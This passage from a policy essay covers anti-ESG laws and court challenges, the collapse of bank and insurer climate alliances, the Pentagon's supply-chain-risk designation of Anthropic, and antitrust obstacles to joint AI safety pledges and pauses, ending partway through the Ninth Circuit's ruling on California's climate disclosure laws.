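- If borrowers repay at the earliest date allowed: $31.8 billion × 0.00144 × 6.2 years ≈ $284 million.
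- If the bonds run to maturity: $31.8 billion × 0.00144 × 11 years ≈ $504 million.

Politicians and journalists usually quote figures from the 2022 version of *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, which put the extra cost at $303 million to $532 million on about $32 billion borrowed. That is 0.95 to 1.66 cents per dollar borrowed, spread over the life of the bonds. The revised range, which uses updated data, is 0.89 to 1.58 cents. A city borrowing $100 million pays about $144,000 more a year.

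The direction of the effect is convincing, but there are several reasons to be careful with the total:

- **It covers two laws.** Four of the five banks had adopted policies on lending to gun businesses, and Garrett and Ivanov think SB 19, the firearms law, was aimed at them in particular. Critics of anti-ESG laws often attribute the whole cost to the dispute over oil.
- **It covers only eight months.** Other banks had little time to expand. Citigroup was already back by April 2022 with a $1.2 billion airport deal. The same paper projects an extra $416 million a year if all Texas public debt eventually paid the higher rate, but only on the assumption that no new banks arrive and enforcement doesn't weaken.
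- **The yield data are noisy.** The increase is statistically significant when the eight months are pooled, but not in any single quarter. A version that matched borrowers more closely on size and type of debt put the increase for the most reliant ones at 0.27 points, compared with 0.38.
- **It might be too low.** The sum assumes that borrowers who had never used the five banks lost nothing. One test found that their yields rose too, by about 0.05 points.

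The study also did not measure any benefit. Oklahoma's treasurer, Todd Russ, who had blacklisted seven firms including JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, defended that state's law by saying that oil and gas are important to its economy and that banks were dropping companies that fail ESG criteria, as Bond Case Briefs (2024) reported. A state might reasonably pay something to keep credit available to its main industry. But to make that case, supporters would need evidence that the laws increased lending to oil companies, and bond market data can't provide it. The same report cites a consultancy's estimate that a Texas-style law would have cost Oklahoma $49 million in extra interest on a year's bonds. That figure is an extrapolation and has the same weaknesses as the Texas estimate.

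Texas did not repeal its laws, even though they cost one or two cents on the dollar. Few taxpayers can see this cost because it is part of the interest on school and road bonds. The Dallas Observer reported that finance experts were still complaining about it at a Texas conference in 2026.

The study also suggests that companies are better able to resist this kind of pressure when the customer demanding a change is a small part of their business. The banks that left submitted about 8% of their auction bids in Texas, compared with 21% for the underwriters that stayed.

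### Court challenges in Texas, Missouri and Oklahoma

Judge Alan Albright struck down SB 13 in February 2026, after the American Sustainable Business Council sued on behalf of two investment firms on the comptroller's list. He held that the law violated the First Amendment because its reference to "any action" intended to penalise fossil-fuel companies could include criticising them. One of the firms had joined a climate strike in 2019. He also found the law too vague. The comptroller had listed companies that gave ordinary business reasons for their actions, and never explained why he rejected those reasons.

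The ruling does not affect the firearms law, and it may not settle the law on energy boycotts. Albright relied partly on two earlier decisions against a Texas law on boycotts of Israel, which had the same "any action" clause, but an appeals court had set both decisions aside on jurisdictional grounds. In 2022 another federal appeals court upheld a similar Arkansas law by interpreting it to cover only business decisions, not speech. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Fossil Fuels Ruling May Be a Step Back for ‘Anti-ESG’ Laws* (2026) suggests that valid anti-ESG laws could now be harder to write. A state could still try a narrower definition of a boycott.

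Missouri's consent rules lasted about a year. They required brokers and advisers to have clients sign a state-written statement acknowledging that the advice was not solely about maximising financial return. In August 2024 a federal judge permanently blocked the rules, holding that federal securities and pension law already covered the subject and that the mandatory statement was unconstitutional compelled speech.

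In Oklahoma, a retired public employee named Don Keenan challenged the state's boycott law, arguing that it put politics ahead of pensioners. Oklahoma's constitution requires officials to run public pension funds solely for the benefit of their members. A state judge accepted the argument and blocked the law in 2024, and the state appealed to its supreme court. Republicans had cited the same duty to pensioners in their arguments against ESG.

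In August 2025, Judge Albright suspended Texas's law on proxy advisers for the two largest advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, just before it was due to take effect.

Opponents of these laws have done well in the lower courts. But SB 13 was in force for more than four years before Albright's ruling, long enough for several banks to leave the state and for BlackRock to leave its climate groups, which the ruling can't make it rejoin.

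### The "woke AI" order

The federal government began putting political conditions on AI purchases in July 2025, with Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. On neutrality, the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers should not build into a model's answers. Contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

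"Ideological" is about as hard to define as "boycott" was in Texas, and it gives officials similar room to favour some vendors over others. In other respects the order is closer to a pecuniary-factor law. It governs the product an agency buys, and developers can still sell something different to everyone else. They can also largely comply by disclosing to the agency the instructions and evaluations behind a model.

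In December 2025 guidance, the White House told agencies to collect documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which are technical summaries of how a model was built and tested. Safety researchers had been asking developers to publish model cards for years. Without using the word "safety" for the requirement, an order opposing one set of company values therefore made part of an AI safety norm a condition of selling to the government.

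### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The federal government used the same power much more harshly in its dispute with Anthropic over Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the department did not treat those terms as a danger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

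In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and made "any lawful use" a standard term for all the department's AI contracts.

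On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department would designate it a supply chain risk unless it agreed within three days. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. That would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security, which is more or less the opposite of calling it a risk.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on March 3.

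Outside the military, the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

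The government's case had grounds beyond politics. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that elected and accountable officials must decide how to conduct a war. On this view, a supplier that can withhold, change or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The department also said it could not trust Anthropic to deliver future versions of Claude without hidden changes. A buyer cannot inspect a language model's reasoning the way it can inspect a machine part, so trust in the supplier matters more than usual.

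### Why two courts reached different answers

The department had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27, 2026. The law in that case allows the department to exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had deployed it, or see how the military was using it. The government's justification was a four-page memo, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement, in which it complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

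Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, had undermined it himself by emailing Amodei the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. But her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

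The challenge to the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

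On September 25 the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves other contractors uncertain about their own position.

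The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Lin ruled against the much broader bans on civilian agencies' use of Claude and on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by November 20. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

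### How a military buyer differs from a state treasurer

Texas and the Pentagon both tried to change a company's policy by threatening its sales, and both gave officials wide discretion over whom to punish. Both also drew in third parties. Texas's SB 13 also counted shunning an oil company's business partners as a boycott, and Hegseth told military contractors to shun Anthropic. Some responsible-investment groups evidently saw the resemblance. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and the Nathan Cummings Foundation joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did the libertarian Cato Institute. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government.

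The military has a better argument than the states do for caring about a supplier's policies. Citigroup's rules on lending to gun shops did not affect how well it sold a school district's bonds, but Anthropic's limits applied to the product the department was buying. A commander might reasonably object to software that comes with conditions on its use. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to cut off the Treasury's access to Claude or bar a defense contractor from using it on unrelated work.

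Judges also defer more to the executive on national security than they do to a state comptroller. This puts AI developers at a serious disadvantage, because frontier models have obvious military uses and officials can describe many disputes about them as security matters. National security concerns helped bring back pre-release testing in 2026, but they also strengthen the government's legal position when it wants a company to remove a limit.

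Frontier models, however, have few good substitutes. Texas had 62 underwriters bidding in its auctions and lost five, and one of those, Citigroup, soon tried to return. The federal government, by contrast, went back to Anthropic. In April 2026, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's new model with advanced hacking skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A company with a less capable model would have had much less bargaining power.

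Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, so the norm survived as company policy, but it is weaker in military practice. The limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the department can buy from developers that accept "all lawful uses". Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not change that. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the only limits on military AI are those Congress has written into law, which apply to every supplier.

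## Why joint climate pledges collapsed and what that means for joint AI pledges

Anthropic's two prohibitions were its own policy, so only Anthropic could give them up. A joint pledge by competitors is more fragile, because any member can leave and the agreement may be illegal. Starting in 2022, Republican officials used both weaknesses to attack the climate pledges of insurers, fund managers and banks.

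### How the climate groups lost their members

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance was the first to collapse. Eight large European insurers founded it with UN backing in July 2021, and it grew to about 30 members. On March 31, 2023, the German reinsurer Munich Re left, saying that insurers could do little to pursue climate goals collectively without serious antitrust risk. Zurich and Hannover Re left in April. On May 15, Republican attorneys general from 23 states wrote to the members that the alliance's targets might break antitrust law. AXA, which chaired the alliance, left within two weeks, as did Swiss Re and Allianz. By the summer, more than half the members had left. The alliance stopped requiring members to set targets that July, and the UN replaced it with a discussion forum in April 2024.

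Climate Action 100+ asked less of its members. Its roughly 700 investors pressed the companies with the highest emissions to disclose and reduce them. In February 2024, the bond manager Pimco and the fund arms of JP Morgan and State Street left, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. Goldman Sachs's fund arm left in August. The group carried on with a more European membership.

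The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Goldman Sachs left on December 6, 2024, a month after Trump's election, and the other five of the six largest US banks had left by January 7. Canada's big banks followed within weeks, and then several Japanese ones. The alliance loosened its climate requirements in April 2025 to keep the rest, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. In August it paused its work and asked the remaining members to vote on its future, and it closed on October 3.

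Some of the alliance's practices outlasted it. Its guidance on setting climate targets remains public for any bank to use, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), and Singapore Law Watch (2025) reported that local banks were continuing with their net-zero plans. The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that five of the six largest US banks still had internal targets after leaving, although the Sierra Club considers those targets too weak. A sister group for fund managers survived by asking less of its members. It suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock left, and that October it stopped asking members to aim for net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

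### How a climate pledge becomes an antitrust case

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output are among these, because lower supply normally means higher prices.

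Republican officials argued that a shared climate pledge was an agreement of this kind. In their view, rival banks that promise to cut the emissions tied to their loans are in effect agreeing to lend less to oil and coal companies, which will then produce less and charge more. The argument has gaps, since banks in the alliance set their own targets and chose their own customers. Banks also don't compete with coal mines, so any effect on coal prices would be indirect.

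Officials could put pressure on members without closing those gaps. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their membership in the banking alliance. The House Judiciary Committee, led by Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed fund managers and climate groups, and in June 2024 its staff published a report accusing Climate Action 100+ of being a "climate cartel". The committee's Democrats rejected the theory. A congressional committee can't bring an antitrust case, but it can make companies hand over internal emails, which others may use in court.

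Texas v. BlackRock put a version of the theory before a judge. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street on November 27, 2024, and two more states joined later. They alleged that the three asset managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to make the companies produce less. This version has fewer gaps than the one about banks, because shareholders in coal companies can profit when coal becomes scarce and expensive. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, filed a statement in the case.

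On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed most claims to proceed. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists the signs of coordination he accepted as plausible: the managers had joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, met the coal companies' executives and voted alike on disclosure. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had broken the law. But almost any joint pledge involves the first two of those signs.

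Vanguard settled the states' case in February 2026, paying $29.5 million and admitting no wrongdoing. The payment was trivial for a firm that manages trillions, and the other terms matter more. According to ESG Dive, Vanguard's US businesses must stay out of groups with "climate-focused investment or stewardship objectives". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) adds that Vanguard may not threaten to sell shares in order to change how companies behave. The states obtained by contract restrictions that no court had ordered. BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* records that in March they asked the judge to remove claims based on higher electricity bills, arguing that electricity buyers are too far removed from the coal market, and that the states opposed this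 in April.

### Why one exit leads to another

When the banking alliance closed, no court had found that joining a climate alliance was illegal. The law was much the same in January 2025 as in 2021, when the banks joined. Political pressure had increased, and each departure made the next more likely.

Suppose ten companies belong to an alliance. Membership is worth 1 to the least committed company, 2 to the next, and so on up to 10. It also brings lawsuits, subpoenas and lost contracts, and the members split the fixed total cost of these equally. A company leaves when its share exceeds what membership is worth to it.

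| Total exposure | Round | Members | Share each | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 3.00 | Those valuing membership at 1 and 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 8 | 3.75 | The one at 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 7 | 4.29 | The one at 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 6 | 5.00 | Nobody |
| 36 | 1 | 10 | 3.60 | Those at 1, 2 and 3 |
| 36 | 2 | 7 | 5.14 | Those at 4 and 5 |
| 36 | 3 | 5 | 7.20 | Those at 6 and 7 |
| 36 | 4 | 3 | 12.00 | Those at 8, 9 and 10 |

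At a total pressure of 30, the group settles at six members, but any higher total empties it. When the *n* most committed companies remain, the least committed of them values membership at 11 − *n* and bears the total divided by *n*. It stays only if the total is no more than *n* × (11 − *n*), which never exceeds 30 when *n* is a whole number. At a total of 31, even the company that valued membership at 10 leaves, although it would have accepted three times its original share.

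Actual legal exposure doesn't divide so neatly, because a smaller alliance has less power over any market, and the legal case against it may weaken as members leave. But membership also loses value, since it was partly meant to stop rivals from taking the business a bank turned away. Barclays gave a related reason when it left in August 2025, saying that most global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans.

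The six American banks' exits are weaker evidence of a chain reaction, because all six were reacting to the same election. The spread to other countries is harder to explain by the election, though HSBC, Barclays and UBS all have American businesses to protect.

### What AI developers do together

The nearest AI equivalent to the climate alliances is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, or any startup. The forum helps its members share information about safety and security but does not ask them to build or sell less.

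Even so, its members are cautious. Several American developers accuse Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on a rival model's outputs to copy its abilities. No single developer sees enough of the suspicious accounts to identify a whole campaign. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that because of antitrust concerns, members had been conservative even about discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes this testimony in arguing for a change in the law.

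The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 work differently. Sixteen developers signed them at the AI summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and its promise does not depend on what other companies do. That makes the commitments fairly safe under antitrust law, but it also limits their value, since a company that stops alone may simply lose its lead.

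AI companies can also abandon a joint pledge less visibly than banks could. The Seoul signatories have no alliance to resign from, so a company can neglect its promise without announcing anything. This leaves opponents without a membership to attack, but it also prevents outsiders from counting departures.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) covers possible forms of cooperation, from sharing test methods to pausing development together. The risk ratings below are approximate and apply the principles Felstead describes.

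| Joint activity | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing separate safety frameworks, as agreed in Seoul | Low | Each company decides for itself |
| Sharing test methods and reports of accidents | Low to moderate | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason, but companies must not reveal prices or launch plans |
| Writing a common safety standard | Moderate | Large companies could use it to shut out smaller ones |
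| Hiring the same auditor, under separate contracts, to trigger pauses | Substantial | One company's failed test stops a rival's work |
| Signing an agreement to pause | High | It looks like an agreement to restrict output |

Companies have sometimes used joint standards to shut out competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct. A standard written by six of the richest AI developers would raise suspicions of the same motive, particularly if it required tests that only a large company could afford. Letting startups, academics and outside testers help write it would reduce the risk.

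A joint pause is the hardest case. For rivals to trust its promise to stop, a company would need to tell them about failed tests, let someone verify that it has stopped, and accept a penalty for cheating. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that these same features prove an agreement exists. Safety isn't a reliable defense either. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

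Each exit also matters more when there are only a few frontier developers. Any one bank's departure removed only a small part of the banking alliance, but if one of four leading developers abandons a joint slowdown, the other three lose most of their reason to continue. However, a handful of companies can watch one another more closely than 150 banks could.

### The slowdown talks of September 2026

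AI developers have already faced a lawsuit of this kind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development in an essay, and wrote that some safety conversations between competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for a waiver. The next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

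On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The suit, Buist v. Anthropic, seeks triple damages and an injunction. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), it relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

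The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and publicly supporting a slowdown is different from agreeing to delay a particular model. But the suit gives executives a reason to say less in public about working together. Saying less would hurt safety, because outsiders already have little evidence of what the companies do.

Roe suggests that supporters of shareholder activism might have done better to aim for modest change "under the radar", because their visible success provoked opponents. AI developers' experience so far fits this advice. The forum has shared information for years without much hostility, while talk of a slowdown led to a lawsuit almost immediately.

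The Trump administration's reaction depended on the purpose of the cooperation. In April 2026 it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, which helps the US compete with China. When Amodei asked for a waiver to slow down, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that this was his personal opinion. The administration has since dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

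### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects defined conduct from legal action. The mildest proposal is for the Justice Department and the FTC to publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they consider lawful. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, without replacing them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines, and the free-market group CEI was among those that wanted the guidelines to cover AI safety.

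For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum about an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Federal guidance would not bind state attorneys general, who brought the case against BlackRock, or private consumers, who brought the case against the AI developers. The Justice Department and the FTC could also withdraw the guidance, as they did with the guidelines they issued in 2000.

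A statute would give better protection. In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would let companies share information about listed dangers, including help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and theft by China or three other countries. To reduce those dangers, companies could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the danger and the scope of the delay.

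Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose. The leading developers might find this difficult, because a slowdown that protects the public can also preserve their lead. Even if they proved it, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay by showing that the delay would probably increase the listed dangers overall. An administration hostile to slowing down could argue, for instance, that a delay would help China catch up. The bill would therefore protect companies better against private and state lawsuits than against a president determined to stop them.

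The Schiff–Banks bill is modeled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The two antitrust agencies had issued reassuring guidance in 2014, but companies remained nervous, and Congress passed the law the next year. The law has support from both parties, but its protections now depend on a stopgap that expires on December 11, 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The Schiff–Banks bill would avoid this problem because it has no expiry date, but Congress has yet to pass it. Senators had already tried to put a narrow AI antitrust exemption into the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

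Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop at defined danger levels would be the cleanest solution but is unlikely in the near term. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another, so they would need no exemption. They also could not leave, which would prevent the chain of exits that helped end the banking alliance.

### Whether antitrust is an excuse

Some critics think the companies exaggerate the legal danger. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is less hostile but argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. The companies' conduct gives this view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and Altman was ready to go ahead with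 talks on slowing down without one.

The companies also have commercial reasons to avoid cooperating, and citing a legal obstacle sounds more respectable than saying they don't want to help a rival. Even people who helped shape the Schiff–Banks bill accept, in a Just Security article, that competition and personal rivalries may play a part.

But the fear is real, and a legal threat can deter cautious companies long before a court decides whether it has merit. Munich Re left the insurance alliance before the attorneys general had written to it, and Vanguard paid $29.5 million without any finding of wrongdoing. The 2025 tests covered only models that were already public, and Felstead suspects that antitrust worries may be one reason.

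The excuse is least convincing for work at the top of the table, such as publishing frameworks and sharing test methods, and most convincing for a binding joint pause. A company that wants to prove its good faith can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a specific plan. Getting a letter often takes months, which is too slow for an emergency but fast enough for a standard or pause agreement that developers prepare in advance.

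## Disclosure rules in the agencies and the courts

Disclosure is the part of ESG that came closest to becoming binding law across the United States, and companies cannot withdraw from a law as they can from an alliance. California passed two climate reporting statutes in 2023, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a national rule in 2024. The main American statutes on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are also largely disclosure laws. They require developers to publish or report how they handle dangerous capabilities, but mostly let developers decide how to handle them.

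Disclosure laws have two weak points. A new president can change who runs the agency in charge, and companies can argue that the First Amendment protects them from having to speak. The First Amendment also helped the firms on Texas's blacklist and helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, but companies challenging disclosure laws use it to withhold information.

### How the SEC disowned its climate rule

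The SEC adopted its climate rule on March 6, 2024, with three Democratic commissioners in favour and two Republicans against. The rule would have required public companies to describe climate risks that were material to their finances, and larger ones to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions where these were material. An earlier draft also covered Scope 3 emissions, but the commission dropped that requirement after strong opposition from business.

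Republican-led states and business groups sued despite the concession, and on April 4 the commission suspended the rule until the courts decided. The lawsuits had halted the rule while Democrats still ran the commission, seven months before Trump won the election.

In March 2025 the commission, under Republican control, voted to stop defending the rule. A group of Democratic-led states continued to defend it. That July the commission asked the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court with the case, to rule anyway, which might have spared the commission from having to repeal the rule itself. The court refused, and in September it put the case on hold until the commission either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. The commission moved to withdraw the rule only in 2026, and Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates already question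 whether the reversal is legal.

An agency can stop defending a rule in court by holding one vote and sending the court a letter. It does not have to consult the public, and judges rarely review its reasons. To repeal the rule, it has to publish a proposal, estimate the economic effects, invite comments, answer the main objections and vote again. Opponents can then sue. In 1983, after the Reagan administration scrapped a rule on car safety restraints, the Supreme Court held that an agency must give reasons for repealing a rule just as it must for adopting one. An agency that disputes its own earlier findings also has to explain why, and the SEC had spent hundreds of pages in 2024 explaining why investors needed climate information.

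Because of these procedures, the rule was still formally in place about two years after its adoption, but no company had ever had to report under it. A future federal regulation on frontier models could end up the same way if a lawsuit suspends it before the first deadline and the agency's next leaders choose not to defend it.

### The tests for compelled speech

California's climate laws don't depend on the SEC, so their opponents went to court. When a government makes a company publish information about its products, it is regulating the company's speech, and judges then have to choose how strictly to examine the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, a judge would typically work through them like this:

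1. **Does the law dictate what a company must say?** If so, the starting point is strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
2. **Is the required statement commercial speech?** The core example is an advertisement, but courts have extended the category to information that helps people judge an actual or potential transaction. If the statement falls outside it, strict scrutiny applies.
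3. **If it is commercial, is it also "purely factual and uncontroversial"?** Then a court may use the lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. The requirement must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.
4. **If it is commercial but *Zauderer* does not apply**, the court uses intermediate scrutiny, from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*. The government's interest must be substantial, the law must directly advance it, and the law must not be more extensive than necessary.

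Much depends on the second and third questions, and judges disagree about both. Some treat *Zauderer* as the normal test for any factual disclosure, and courts have applied it to cigarette warnings and meat-origin labels. Others think it covers only disclosures that correct misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view, but if it spread, many ordinary product labels would become harder to defend.

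### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's climate laws

California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

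Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued to block both laws (Stempel 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright refused to suspend either law. He considered the emissions figures factual and uncontroversial, and thought the risk reports would probably survive intermediate scrutiny (FBT Gibbons, *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*). That November the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 in a one-page order that gave no reasons, about six weeks before the first reports were due.

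The court gave its reasons on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. It found that the reporting duties concerning a company's own emissions may go ahead, but that the rest are probably unconstitutional.

The majority classed Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to potential investors. The judges wrote that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). They applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* might apply instead. California had substantial interests in giving investors accurate data and in cutting emissions. As evidence for the second, it had studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by roughly 7% to 8%.

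The court rejected a third interest that California had asserted, preventing misleading claims. The state had pointed to companies that advertise their environmental credentials while lobbying against climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court did not consider this inherently misleading and found no proof that companies discussing climate change routinely mislead people.

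**Scope 3 emissions** come from suppliers, customers and other third parties, so the majority considered them too remote from the company's own business for reporting them to be commercial speech. The requirement then failed strict scrutiny on accuracy, because a company would have to collect the numbers from firms it doesn't control or estimate them from industry averages. The court also thought voluntary reporting, or estimates by the state itself, would burden speech less, and California had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

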